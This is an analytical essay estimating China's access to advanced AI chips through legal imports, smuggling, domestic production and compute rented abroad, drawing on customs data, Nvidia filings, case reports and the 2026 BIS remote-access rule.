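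They then tested whether the gap was larger for products with higher import taxes, and found that each extra percentage point of tax widened it by about 3 percent. At that rate, if China recorded all imports of a lightly taxed product, it would record only about three quarters of the imports of a product taxed 10 percentage points more.

Much of the evasion involved false labels. The gap was larger when similar products had lower taxes, which suggests that importers declared highly taxed goods as similar, lower-taxed ones. When Fisman and Wei allowed for this relabelling, they found no sign that importers under-reported the total quantity of goods. In 1996, for example, the gap was 64 percent higher for the most heavily taxed types of furniture than for the least taxed. In 1997 China introduced a uniform rate for furniture, and the difference shrank to about 3 percent.

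The size of the gap alone could not measure smuggling. Across all the products, the average gap was negative, meaning that China recorded more imports from Hong Kong than Hong Kong said it had exported. The likely cause is that Hong Kong also passed on foreign goods worth more than five times its own exports to China, and Chinese customs officers sometimes recorded these as Hong Kong products. There was no reason for this error to be worse for heavily taxed goods, so Fisman and Wei could still look for smuggling by comparing the gaps for products taxed at different rates.

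Export controls on AI chips have no equivalent to this scale of tax rates. A chip either needs a licence or doesn't, and customs statistics put both kinds in the same category. Fisman and Wei could treat Hong Kong's figures as accurate because it was the importers who had a tax to avoid. With chips, the exporter has the stronger reason to lie, since American law forbids the sale and Chinese law doesn't. If the exporter hides the chips and the importer declares them honestly, China's imports will exceed its partners' exports, and the gap will have the opposite sign. If both declare a server containing the chips as an ordinary computer, there may be no gap.

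Exporters and importers sometimes misreport the same trade for unrelated reasons. Ferrantino, Liu and Wang (2009) studied Chinese exports to the United States and found strong evidence that exporters under-reported them in China to avoid value-added tax. They also found evidence of tariff evasion at the American border and indirect evidence of money laundering. A discrepancy in the records of computer shipments could have any of these causes.

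### What a customs code leaves out

Countries classify traded goods with a shared system of numbered codes. Laptops, tablets and AI servers all fall under heading 8471. Nvidia puts its AI servers in the subcategory 8471.50 and its separate accelerators and graphics cards in 8473.30, according to Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366% chip shipment surge to Malaysia*. The article also quotes the researcher Lennart Heim, who saw the pattern he expected of AI chips in a third code, 8471.8. An analyst who follows only one of these codes could miss a large shipment or mistake a change in how goods are classified for a change in trade.

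Customs offices also report the dollar value of shipments more consistently than the number of chips, and the same total could represent quite different amounts of compute, even if it was all spent on AI hardware. For example, $1.87 billion would buy about 75,000 H100s at $25,000 each. If an eight-chip B200 server costs $300,000, the same money would buy about 50,000 B200s, which would provide about 125,000 H100e.

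Indirect shipping routes can also make trade statistics and company records misleading. The Wire China reports that the company Hao Global bought 60 H100 baseboards (circuit boards that each hold up to eight chips) from Lenovo for $10.8 million in October 2024. Hao Global told Lenovo that the user was in the United States, but the real buyer was in Shenzhen. A courier took the boards from North Carolina to New York and flew them to Singapore and then Hong Kong. American statistics could list them as exports to Singapore or to Hong Kong, depending on the destination given in the paperwork, while Lenovo's sales records would show a domestic order.

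Even governments can lose track of where servers go. When Singapore investigated a suspected fraud involving servers in early 2025, its minister K. Shanmugam said that the servers had gone to Malaysia but that Singapore didn't know whether they had stayed there (Fortune, 2025). Singapore had to ask Malaysia and the United States for help.

Indirect shipping routes may be a sign of evasion. Fisman, Moustakerski and Wei (2005), in *Offshoring Tariff Evasion*, found that traders sent a larger share of goods to China through Hong Kong when Chinese tariffs on them were higher, although the detour brought no legal tax advantage. An equivalent test for chips would check whether more shipments took indirect routes after each tightening of the controls. But chips also pass through several countries for legitimate reasons, because one company may make the chip in Taiwan, another may build the server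 in a second country, and a third may install it in yet another.

### Nvidia's Singapore revenue

According to its accounts, Nvidia billed customers in Singapore for $9.0 billion in the quarter that ended in April 2025, which was 20 percent of its revenue and more than it billed in China. The figure looks suspicious because a city-state of about six million people could hardly use that many chips.

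Singapore's share of Nvidia's revenue mostly reflects where customers are billed. Nvidia's *Form 10-Q* (2025) says that customers use Singapore to centralise their invoices and that the products are "almost always shipped elsewhere". More than 99 percent of the revenue from controlled data-centre chips billed there came from orders by customers based in the United States. The pattern continued in the next quarter, when Singapore's share was 22 percent, according to Nvidia's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025). Voronoi (2025), a site for data graphics, reports that Nvidia billed $23.7 billion to Singapore in the financial year that ended in January 2025, but that shipments there were less than 2 percent of revenue, or under $2.6 billion.

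Nvidia later switched from sorting its revenue by billing address to sorting it by the location of the customer's headquarters. Nvidia's *Segment Information*, from its next annual filing, recalculates earlier years on the new basis. The table compares the same year's sales under both methods.

| Year ended January 2025 | By billing location | By customer headquarters |
|---|---|---|
| United States | $61.3 billion | $77.5 billion |
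| Singapore | $23.7 billion | no separate figure |
| Taiwan | $20.6 billion | $23.6 billion |
| China, including Hong Kong | $17.1 billion | $25.0 billion |
| Other | $7.9 billion | $4.4 billion |

When Nvidia's revenue is grouped by customers' headquarters instead of billing address, Singapore disappears as a separate entry, and most of its revenue appears to move to the United States. China's total rises by about $8 billion because companies headquartered there had purchases billed to addresses elsewhere. This isn't evidence of $8 billion in smuggling, since the total covers everything Nvidia sells, including gaming cards and legal H20s.

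Nvidia's 99 percent figure limits how many chips could have been diverted through customers based outside the United States. Even if the whole $9.0 billion had been for controlled chips, those customers accounted for less than $90 million of it, or at most 3,000 chips in the quarter at $30,000 each. The figure is much weaker evidence about what American customers did with their chips. A server maker based in California counts as an American customer even if a later buyer sends its servers to China, which is roughly what prosecutors allege happened to servers from Supermicro.

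The headquarters figures have the same weakness. Nvidia estimates that 76 percent of the data-centre revenue from its Taiwanese customers in the following year was for end users in the United States and Europe. Total revenue from those customers was $42.3 billion, so up to about $10 billion of data-centre sales went to users elsewhere. Many of those users are surely in Taiwan, Japan and other permitted places, but the filing doesn't give a breakdown.

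### Malaysia's 366 percent

In spring 2025, a jump in Taiwan's computer exports to Malaysia attracted similar suspicion. They rose from $402 million in March 2024 to $1.87 billion in March 2025. These figures cover every kind of computer under heading 8471, although the increase was described in a Tom's Hardware headline as a 366 percent surge in chip shipments. Exports of computer parts, the category in which Nvidia puts its separate accelerators, were only $61 million.

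Ordinary computers probably account for little of the total, even though the code includes them. In March 2023, before the surge, Taiwan's exports under the heading were $3.4 million. One month can be unusual, but Malaysia is unlikely to have suddenly needed more than a billion dollars' worth of Taiwanese laptops. The Economist's *How China is still getting its hands on Nvidia's gear* treats the trade as graphics processors and puts it at $3.6 billion for the first quarter of 2025, nearly as much as in all of 2024. The March figure was almost $2 billion, more than three times February's.

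If these were mostly AI servers, it is harder to establish where they ended up. They could have stayed in Malaysia, which was on track to become the world's third-largest location for data centres by 2026, according to CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*. Some Malaysian data centres serve Chinese companies, which could legally use chips there that they couldn't import.

The timing also suggests a rush to beat a deadline. In January 2025 the US government published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide from 15 May. Anyone planning a Malaysian data centre therefore had good reason to import the servers in March. The government announced in May that it would drop the rule, after the servers had arrived. One month's growth rate can't distinguish a rush from steady smuggling, because the difference would show up in later months, when imports would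 dip after a rush.

Heim suggested another possibility, that companies were processing the hardware in Malaysia before shipping it elsewhere. The dollar value also rises faster than the number of chips if buyers move from H100 servers to more expensive Blackwell ones.

Some of the hardware may well have gone on to China. The US government was worried enough to ask Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips. Trade minister Zafrul Aziz said that Washington wanted to be sure servers reached their data centres and did not "suddenly move to another ship", according to Fortune (2025). But the 366 percent figure is a measure of what entered Malaysia. An estimate of diversion also needs the other half of the account:

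unexplained chips = imports − lawful re-exports − chips installed − chips in storage

Nobody has published all four numbers for Malaysia. For one company, journalists came fairly close.

### Megaspeed: 136,000 chips in, 86,000 found

Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company in Epoch AI's list of alleged cases, rents out Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centres. Its clients include the Chinese technology company Alibaba. Bloomberg compared customs data from Malaysia and Indonesia with Nvidia's own count of Megaspeed's servers. The customs data, compiled by Big Trade Data according to Crypto News Navigator, showed that Megaspeed had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, containing at least 136,000 GPUs, between its founding in 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia had found the equivalent of about 86,000 GPUs at Megaspeed's sites, which leaves 50,000, or 37 percent, unexplained.

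The import figure is plausible. Dividing $4.6 billion by 136,000 gives about $34,000 a chip, which is reasonable for a mixture of H100s and newer chips. An earlier New York Times investigation, summarized in Tom's Hardware's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*, put Megaspeed's purchases at roughly $2 billion. Later purchases could account for much of the difference, since the company was still buying.

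Delays could explain part of the gap. According to Thairath Online, more than half of the 136,000 chips were Blackwells, which only became widely available around the beginning of 2025. If at least 68,000 Blackwells arrived over about 11 months, Megaspeed imported an average of more than 6,000 a month. At that minimum rate, the missing 50,000 chips would equal about eight months of Blackwell imports, which is a long time to leave such expensive hardware uninstalled. But if many of the chips arrived shortly before Nvidia made its count, a shorter delay would explain more of the gap.

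The two records may also cover different servers. A server that entered Malaysia and later moved to Indonesia could appear in both countries' import data and be counted twice unless the compilers matched the entries. Nvidia counted servers that Megaspeed owned, so the catalogue would leave out any that Megaspeed had lawfully sold. Some servers could have gone to a third country, such as Thailand, where a related company operates. Errors could also make the true gap larger. Customs data may miss shipments, which is why Bloomberg wrote "at least", and the alleged use of dummy servers in the Supermicro case suggests that an inspector can count machines that don't work.

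Even if 50,000 chips left Megaspeed's data centres, the records don't show that they went to China, so Epoch AI's range for this case starts at zero. The strongest evidence would be a list of serial numbers from Megaspeed's imports that matched chips found in China, but nobody has published such a list.

Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it follows American and local laws on shipments of advanced technology, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026). A spokesperson also described its services as permitted cloud activity. That addresses Chinese companies' use of its chips in Malaysia or Indonesia, which the rules allowed at the time, but it doesn't account for the 50,000.

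American officials have had more information than journalists. AiSeek's *US blacklists Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department began investigating in 2024, asked Nvidia in May 2025 for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and inspected a site with Singaporean officials that June. Faisal's *US Adds Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist in Nvidia Chip-Smuggling Scandal* (2026) reports that the Justice Department was leading a criminal investigation by November 2026.

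On 23 November 2026, BIS filed a rule adding Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to its Entity List. Suppliers now need a licence to sell them anything that American export rules cover, and applications face a presumption of denial. *US blacklists Megaspeed* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the reason as suspected diversion to China. The rule cites only a "significant risk" that the companies are or will become involved in diversion to unauthorised users, and *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) points out that it doesn't say diversion occurred.

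The listing should only slightly raise an analyst's estimate of the number of missing chips. BIS probably saw sales records and inspection results that Bloomberg didn't have, and it still considered the risk serious. But BIS can act on a risk without estimating how many chips are missing, and the rule doesn't give a number.

### Records of single shipments

Some customs data list individual shipments, with the names of the sender and receiver. All Eyes on Wagner (2025), an open-source investigation group, used such records to trace shipments of 8 and 16 A100s from a Vietnamese company, Etron Vietnam Technologies, to Elb International in Hong Kong in 2024. Company records and press reports linked both companies to the Chinese electronics group Etron. These chips would not stand out in national totals because they are a tiny part of Vietnam's computer trade.

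In the largest published search of this kind, covering 2023 to 2025, C4ADS (2026) found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that passed through Vietnam, India or Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China. They were worth about $13.4 million in total, which is perhaps 500 to 1,300 chips, depending on whether they were mostly H100s or older A100s. That would be less than half a percent of Epoch AI's central estimate of 466,000 chips for 2024 and 2025. Hao Global's first order was worth nearly as much as all 50 shipments combined.

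C4ADS says its findings "almost certainly understate" the true amount because it counted only chips that the documents named. This is right, but there is no good way to scale the number up, because the average shipment was worth only $268,000, about as much as a single server. Small traders who write "A100" on a customs form are unlikely to be typical of professionals moving thousands of chips. The same problem affects C4ADS's count of at least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, in contracts of Chinese universities and research institutes between July 2025 and January 2026. Both counts prove that the trade exists but are of little use for estimating its size.

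### Why Russia is easier to study

Researchers have had better customs data on controlled electronics reaching Russia since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Data companies have sold Russian import records that list individual shipments, often with the manufacturer, value, weight and country of dispatch. Using these records and other countries' export statistics, economists found that trade in sanctioned goods shifted towards intermediaries such as Turkey, Hong Kong and Russia's neighbours in Central Asia, and that Russian buyers often paid more than buyers elsewhere.

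The price calculation compares what buyers in Russia pay with what unrestricted buyers pay. In an invented example, the price of a component rises from $100 to $160 in Russia after the controls, and from $100 to $110 in other countries. The 10 percent increase elsewhere reflects ordinary inflation or scarcity, so the mark-up due to the restriction is 160 ÷ 110 − 1, or about 45 percent. This mark-up is a much closer measure of friction than a count of smuggled goods. The calculation also covers many recorded purchases, whereas the B300 prices in China come from a few brokers.

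Three conditions make this possible for Russia and are mostly missing for China. In 2022 Russia made it legal to import many goods without the manufacturer's consent, so importers had less reason to disguise them at the Russian border. Outside researchers can get Russian shipment records, but China doesn't make comparable records generally available, so they have to search the records of countries along the route. And many of the components Russia buys are standard parts with a model number, so their prices can be compared across thousands of transactions. Prices of AI servers are harder to compare because the servers differ in memory, networking and warranty, and one order can be worth more than a year of trade in a cheaper chip.

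### The records that would help most

A register of serial numbers would resolve more of these questions than any improvement in trade statistics. Nvidia and the server makers could record which chips they shipped to each buyer, and inspectors could later ask to see a sample of them. If an inspector chose 400 serial numbers at random from Megaspeed's 136,000 chips, the share the company couldn't produce would give the overall missing share to within about five percentage points. Choosing the numbers at random and at short notice would also make it harder to stage an inspection with dummy or borrowed machines. C4ADS likewise recommends verifying the end user after the sale, when most checks have already finished.

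Separate customs codes for AI accelerators and the servers that contain them would be the next most useful change, provided that Taiwan, Malaysia, Singapore and Hong Kong all adopted them and published chip counts as well as dollar values. Re-export records matter as much as import records, because Malaysia's 366 percent increase would have been far easier to interpret alongside a figure for re-exports. New codes wouldn't detect false customs declarations, but they would make them easier to prosecute.

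To measure friction, analysts also need to know what Chinese buyers paid, when they ordered and when the servers arrived. Invoices with these details would show the extra cost and delay directly. Prosecutors probably hold such invoices from several of the cases they have brought. If they published them with the names removed, analysts could compare real transactions with the prices quoted in Shenzhen, although the cases that reach court may not be typical.

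## Rented compute abroad: access without possession

Customs records, invoices and serial numbers help analysts trace a chip to the building where it runs, but they don't show who uses it over the internet. A count of chips inside China therefore misses the compute that Chinese companies rent abroad, which may be their largest source. In April 2026 ChinaTalk estimated remote access at about 1,026,000 H100 equivalents, more than it estimated for legal imports, smuggling or Chinese production.

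### Why companies could rent what they couldn't buy

Since November 2023 a Chinese company has needed a BIS licence to buy an advanced chip, even for use outside China, but until November 2026 it generally didn't need one to rent the same chip. It could have a foreign operator buy thousands of servers and then rent all of them from that operator for years. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, reports that the largest cloud companies are investing more than $21 billion in AI infrastructure in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. Chinese customers have reserved much of this compute on contracts of five to seven years. In May 2026 Carnegie described such rentals as "perfectly legal", even when the data centre is in the United States.

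The gap existed because BIS controls exports, and renting out a chip doesn't move it. BIS could have attached conditions about remote users to its export licences, but the Carnegie Endowment says it had not historically done so. BIS has even less power over American data centres, because selling a chip to a company operating in the United States isn't an export.

Congress has tried to change this with the Remote Access Security Act, which would treat some forms of remote access as exports. The House of Representatives passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, according to *Remote Access Security Act*, a blog post from the data-centre contractor Introl. In early December, *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, still listed it as future legislation. The article adds that Chinese companies can still legally build data centres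 in the United States and use them from abroad.

### Chips that Chinese subsidiaries bought

The distinction between renting and buying became less clear in May 2025, when the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. Some of that rule's text overlapped with the 2023 requirement for Chinese companies abroad, so it was unclear whether a Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese company still needed a licence.

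On 31 May 2026, BIS issued guidance saying that its 2023 license requirement for advanced chips covers any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, wherever the chips are going, as Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains. The law firm treats the requirement as having been in force all along. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) agrees, but says that the guidance closed a real ambiguity. A BIS spokesperson told Quartz (2026) that the guidance merely clarified existing requirements. Trump administration officials disagreed among themselves about whether there had been a gap, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026).

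Some sellers may have acted as if they needed no licence, whatever the law was. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* says it is unclear how many chips companies exported during that year. The guidance didn't require data centres to stop using or servicing chips they already had.

These chips are easy to leave out of every count because they aren't in China, their owners don't rent them, and a list of smuggling cases would include them only if prosecutors decided the sales were illegal. Nvidia's revenue by customer headquarters should include direct sales to Chinese subsidiaries abroad, but it combines them with Nvidia's other sales to Chinese companies.

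### How ChinaTalk reached a million

Zakaria, the ChinaTalk analyst, started with clusters that Chinese companies have had built abroad for their own use. The most important is in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, where the American cloud company Oracle works with ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Uncertainty about its size affects the total more than uncertainty about any other project. Zakaria added projects by Tencent and Alibaba in Southeast Asia, and used tender documents and press reports to set ranges for rentals in American, European and other Asian data centres. A final multiplier allows for access that nobody has discovered. In simplified form:

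rented compute = identified compute × multiplier for undiscovered access

A Monte Carlo simulation drew values from all these ranges and gave a 90 percent interval of 600,000 to 1.8 million H100e.

The multiplier accounts for compute that hasn't been identified, as the detection rate does in Epoch AI's smuggling estimate. If an analyst had identified 700,000 H100e, a multiplier of 1.2 would give a total of 840,000. A multiplier of 2, which assumes that half of all rented compute has been identified, would give 1.4 million. The right multiplier could be lower than for smuggling because people renting chips legally have less reason to hide, but cloud companies usually keep their customers' orders confidential.

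Public reports give exact chip counts for only a small part of the total. Introl lists 2,300 Blackwell chips that the Chinese company INF Tech rented through an Indonesian data centre, and 15,000 that Tencent secured through Datasection, a Japanese provider. At 2.5 H100e per chip, those two projects come to about 43,000 H100e, or 4 percent of Zakaria's median.

Zakaria calls remote access "the mother of all uncertainties", yet the top of this interval is only three times the bottom, compared with seven times for ChinaTalk's interval for smuggled chips. The smuggling interval is probably too wide, but a factor of three still seems narrow for an estimate that depends on confidential contracts.

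A rough supply-side check also suggests a wider range. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, a May 2026 essay, uses Epoch AI's data to estimate that the main American cloud companies hold about 16 million of the 20 million H100e sold since 2022. If Chinese customers rent 1 percent of that capacity, they get 160,000 H100e, which adds little to the total, but at 5 percent they get 800,000 from these clouds alone, more than Epoch AI's central estimate of all smuggled compute. No public source seems to show whether the share is closer to 1 percent or 5 percent.

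Building-level data are similarly incomplete because some tenants are unknown. Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, used known owners and tenants to estimate that 32 percent of live data-centre capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia is linked to China. If every unknown tenant were Chinese, the share would be 63 percent. These shares cover all data centres, including those with no AI chips, so they can't be converted directly into H100e.

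Later figures are similar to ChinaTalk's for 2026 and much higher for 2027. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, puts foreign cloud access at about 1 million H100e in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. ChinaTalk also gives a figure of 2.8 million, but for China's total compute from all sources. Garcia Herrero, citing the Institute for Progress, reports that rentals could rise from 23 percent of China's compute in 2026 to 32 percent in 2027. The ServerNews and Institute for Progress figures for 2027 both predate the November rule.

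All these estimates measure access rather than use. A data centre in Johor may rent a chip to a Chinese customer one month and an American customer the next, and Zakaria acknowledges that some of the compute on the list is presumably open to American customers too.

### Does distance prevent training?

Zakaria argues that Chinese developers probably can't use overseas compute for large training runs because of latency, the delay as data travels. If so, the million H100e would be much less useful than it appears. A reader of the ChinaTalk article objected that latency shouldn't prevent training, and that Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad are probably the bigger obstacle.

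Latency doesn't seem to be a problem for engineers in Beijing who train a model on chips in Johor. The chips need very fast connections to each other because they constantly exchange results during training, but they are all in the same data centre. The engineers only have to send the training data and instructions, then collect the finished model. Light in an optical fibre takes roughly 45 milliseconds to travel from Beijing to Johor and back, which makes no difference to a job that runs for weeks. Sending the data isn't much of a problem either, since a 60-terabyte collection of text would take about 13 hours over a connection of 10 gigabits a second.

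Latency matters if a developer wants to split one training run between Johor and a data centre in China. Zakaria's warning is therefore a good reason not to treat rented and domestic chips as a single cluster, but it doesn't justify leaving the rented chips out.

Data restrictions could limit some uses more than others. A developer can use rented chips in Malaysia to train on public web pages without exporting anyone's private messages, but serving Chinese users from there, or training on their conversations, is harder.

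BIS designed its November rule to stop Chinese companies from training models abroad, so it evidently believes that they do. Garcia Herrero likewise expects China to lose mainly training capacity.

### The November 2026 rule

BIS published the rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), on 19 November 2026, and it took effect the same day. A press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), says that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI.

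A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. BIS will consider each application individually. The requirement also applies if a data centre buys chips for other customers and later starts renting them to Chinese ones. It exempts "commercial recommender systems", the software that chooses which videos or products to show people.

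That exemption makes counts of rented chips harder to interpret. ByteDance could use the same kind of chip to recommend videos or to train a language model, so the number it uses in Johor won't show how many the rule affects.

Suppliers also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, no matter who the data centre's customers are. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements. BIS chose these countries because it considers the risk of diversion there unusually high.

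The 12 million TPP ceiling allows about 760 H100s or H200s, at roughly 15,800 TPP each. Caixin's *美国限制GPU出口东南亚和巴西 中企海外租用算力之路阻断* (2026) rounds this to 750 and compares it with the 10,000-chip clusters that developers use for training. The ceiling is under 8 percent of such a cluster. A run that takes 60 days on 10,000 H200s would take more than two years on 760, even with no loss of efficiency. A data centre would reach the ceiling with around 300 Blackwell chips, which would fill fewer than 40 servers.

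| Compute | H100e | Multiple of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling without a licence | 760 | 1 |
| INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwell chips | 5,750 | 8 |
| Cluster of 10,000 H200s | 10,000 | 13 |
| Tencent's 15,000 Blackwell chips | 37,500 | 49 |

A developer can't avoid the ceiling just by dividing a cluster between neighbouring buildings. Morrison Foerster explains that the rule adds together "linked data centers", which share work and data over a network as one system. A Chinese company could still rent from 14 unconnected data centres and get more than 10,000 H100e in total. That might be enough to serve a finished model to many users, since each site can run its own copy. It would be a poor way to train a model, because training across the sites would require linking them, and the rule would then count them together. To keep all of ChinaTalk's million H100e without licences, Chinese companies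 would need about 1,350 separate data centres.

Existing rentals did not become illegal immediately. A data centre that already provided more than the ceiling has 90 days to get a licence if it wants to continue, or it may "face future export restrictions". AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) gives the deadline as 17 February 2027. Some shipments already in transit may arrive until 21 December. So a fall in rented compute during November or early December would mostly reflect suppliers' caution, and an absence of closures would be little evidence of whether the rule works.

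The rule says only that BIS will consider putting foreign companies involved in evasion on the Entity List. This threat gives a data centre a strong reason to comply if it plans to buy more Nvidia chips, but less reason if it already has all the chips it wants.

According to Morrison Foerster, the rule also contains "significant but contestable" claims about whether some earlier rentals were legal. Carnegie's view that those rentals were legal was widely shared, but BIS may not accept it in every case.

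### What suppliers did before and after

Suppliers began restricting Chinese customers before the rule existed. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in August that a US agency was mapping how Chinese companies rented chips abroad, after the release of the Chinese model Kimi K3 drew attention to the practice. In early November, about ten days before BIS announced the rule, news sites reported that Nvidia had set limits for its cloud partners.

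The reports differ on what Nvidia asked for. Downing describes a 51 percent non-Chinese quota. Udinmwen (2026), in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*, specifies that 51 percent of revenue must come from outside China. Stan (2026), in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms*, says that Nvidia wouldn't sell to customers who rent more than half their GPUs to Chinese companies.

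A cloud company could pass one test and fail the other. If it rents 520 GPUs to Chinese customers at $4 an hour each and 480 to others at $5, Chinese customers have 52 percent of the GPUs but provide only 46 percent of the revenue. For a large company, both versions are also much looser than the BIS ceiling. A company with 100,000 H100s could rent nearly 50,000 to Chinese customers under Nvidia's limit, but only 760 at one site without a licence.

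After the rule took effect, some sellers went further than either. Stan cites a CNBC report, based on accounts from two people, that sellers were refusing to supply neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) that would rent any of the computing power to Chinese companies. A Chinese start-up that wants to rent 100 H100s can therefore lose its supplier even though the law would allow the rental.

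Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to halt AI server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries, and that Dell and Supermicro told customers there that they couldn't ship servers already on order. Banks reportedly paused loans for related projects. AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule.

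The $12.58 billion in delayed business is hard to convert into lost compute. Tencent's 15,000 Blackwell chips cost $1.2 billion, or $80,000 each. If the delayed business was all for rentals on similar terms, it would amount to about 157,000 chips, or 390,000 H100e, which is more than a third of ChinaTalk's estimate of all rented compute. But some of the customers may not have been Chinese, because any non-American company in the five named countries now needs a licence. The total also counts delays and cancellations equally, although a six-month delay harms a developer far less than a cancellation.

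### Measuring access directly

The number of chips that Chinese companies rent leaves out whether they could rent more, how soon, and for how long. Five measures would help answer these questions, and each is most useful when it compares a Chinese customer with an American one making the same request.

| Measure | Definition | Public data in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips available at once | Largest linked cluster a customer can rent | A few known projects, and the legal ceiling |
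| Waiting time | Time from order to working chips | Some market-wide figures |
| Contract length | Period for which the provider guarantees supply | Five to seven years for some Southeast Asian contracts |
| Refusal rate | Share of requests that providers turn down | Anecdotes only |
| Risk of cut-off | Yearly chance that a provider ends service early | Almost none |

The number of chips available at once matters most for training. A developer who can rent 760 chips in each of 20 places is better off than one who can rent only 760 in total, but may be no closer to training a leading model. Tender documents sometimes give cluster sizes, so this is the easiest of the five measures to build from public records.

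The waiting-time figures, such as those in the research note CFi cited, don't separate Chinese customers from others. A worldwide shortage makes American customers wait too, so only the extra wait for Chinese customers counts as friction.

Analysts need to know a contract's length to compare prices. Tencent's $80,000 per chip is about $3.04 an hour over three years and $1.83 over five, so without the length they can't tell whether Tencent paid a premium. Length alone can also mislead, since a seven-year contract is worth little if BIS can end it after one year.

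The recorded refusal rate could be misleadingly low if Chinese companies know that a provider will refuse them, because few will then ask. Researchers could avoid this problem by sending providers matched enquiries that differ only in where the customer has its headquarters, much as economists send matched job applications to study discrimination in hiring. Nobody appears to have tried this with cloud companies.

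The harm from a cut-off depends on how long the developer takes to find new chips. Suppose a developer keeps its supply for five years on average before losing it. If it finds a replacement in six weeks, it is without compute about 2 percent of the time. If finding one takes a year, it is without compute 17 percent of the time, though its cost per usable hour may hardly change because it pays no rent while it waits. The November rule probably increased both the risk of a cut-off and the wait, so its effect could be much larger than that of either change alone.

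Garcia Herrero suggests watching public signs including rental rates, Malaysia's server imports, licences for Chinese tenants, cancelled leases, and whether the big American cloud companies take over the space. If they do, the data centres will stay full and Malaysia's imports may recover, even though Chinese developers have lost access. Occupancy and import figures therefore can't show whether Chinese developers still have access without information about tenants, which is mostly missing.

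### What clouds could report

Cloud companies already know most of what analysts are trying to estimate. Zakaria asked the four major American providers what share of their compute serves Chinese companies, and none would say. The ChinaTalk article calls for a "know your customer" rule that would require cloud providers to identify their customers and report on them, like one the Biden administration proposed in January 2024.

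A useful report would list where each large customer's ultimate parent company is headquartered, the type and number of chips the customer rents, where those chips are, and when the contract starts and ends. This would replace most of ChinaTalk's guesses for American clouds, and would show whether Chinese customers rent 1 percent or 5 percent of those clouds' capacity. If clouds also recorded when each customer asked for chips and whether the cloud agreed to provide them, the government could calculate waiting times and refusal rates. It could publish totals without revealing any company's orders.

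The November rule will produce some of this information. Suppliers and data centres must check their customers' direct and indirect owners. To keep serving Chinese companies above the ceiling, a data centre must apply for a licence, so BIS should soon have a list of large rentals. The list will omit data centres that stay under the ceiling, those that drop their Chinese customers instead of applying, and those in the United States.

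Carnegie suggests that Washington may have left cloud access open partly because it provides a view of what Chinese technology companies are doing. But *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* says that, as far as its author knows, providers don't share their rental figures with the US government, which weakens this argument.

Reporting would work least well for neoclouds outside the United States, the group on which ChinaTalk has the least information. BIS can make them report as a condition of getting American chips, but a neocloud may rent to a reseller without knowing who the final user is. A Chinese developer could also rent through a company registered in Singapore with a local director. Inspectors would then have to identify the real customer from payments, logins or the origin of the data, much as they now look for the real buyer of a smuggled server.

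## China's total compute, counted from supply and from demand

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies have 2.8 million H100e of compute in total. The largest of the estimate's four parts is the million H100e that Zakaria thinks they can rent abroad. A companion article reached the same total from the compute needed for the work that China's AI models do. If that total is right, China has about 14 percent of the 20 million H100e that the leading chip designers have sold worldwide. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) put China's share of capacity at 12 percent and the American share at 77 percent.

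### Adding up the chips

| Route | Central estimate (H100e) | 90 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1.3 million |
| Chips from Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 million to 4.8 million |

Zakaria is most confident about legal imports, because Nvidia and AMD are public companies whose filings help show what they sold. About 1.5 million H20s account for nearly half of the legally imported compute, and 116,000 H800s account for another quarter. The H800 is a version of the H100 with slower links between chips, which Nvidia could sell to China until October 2023.

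Huawei supplied 78 percent of the Chinese-made compute, with about 600,000 of its Ascend 910B chips and 650,000 of the newer 910C. Alibaba's chip company, T-Head, sold 470,000 chips, but they are so much weaker that they add only 70,500 H100e. Some of this Chinese-made compute still depends on foreign parts. Epoch AI cites a teardown of the 910C that found TSMC processors and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix.

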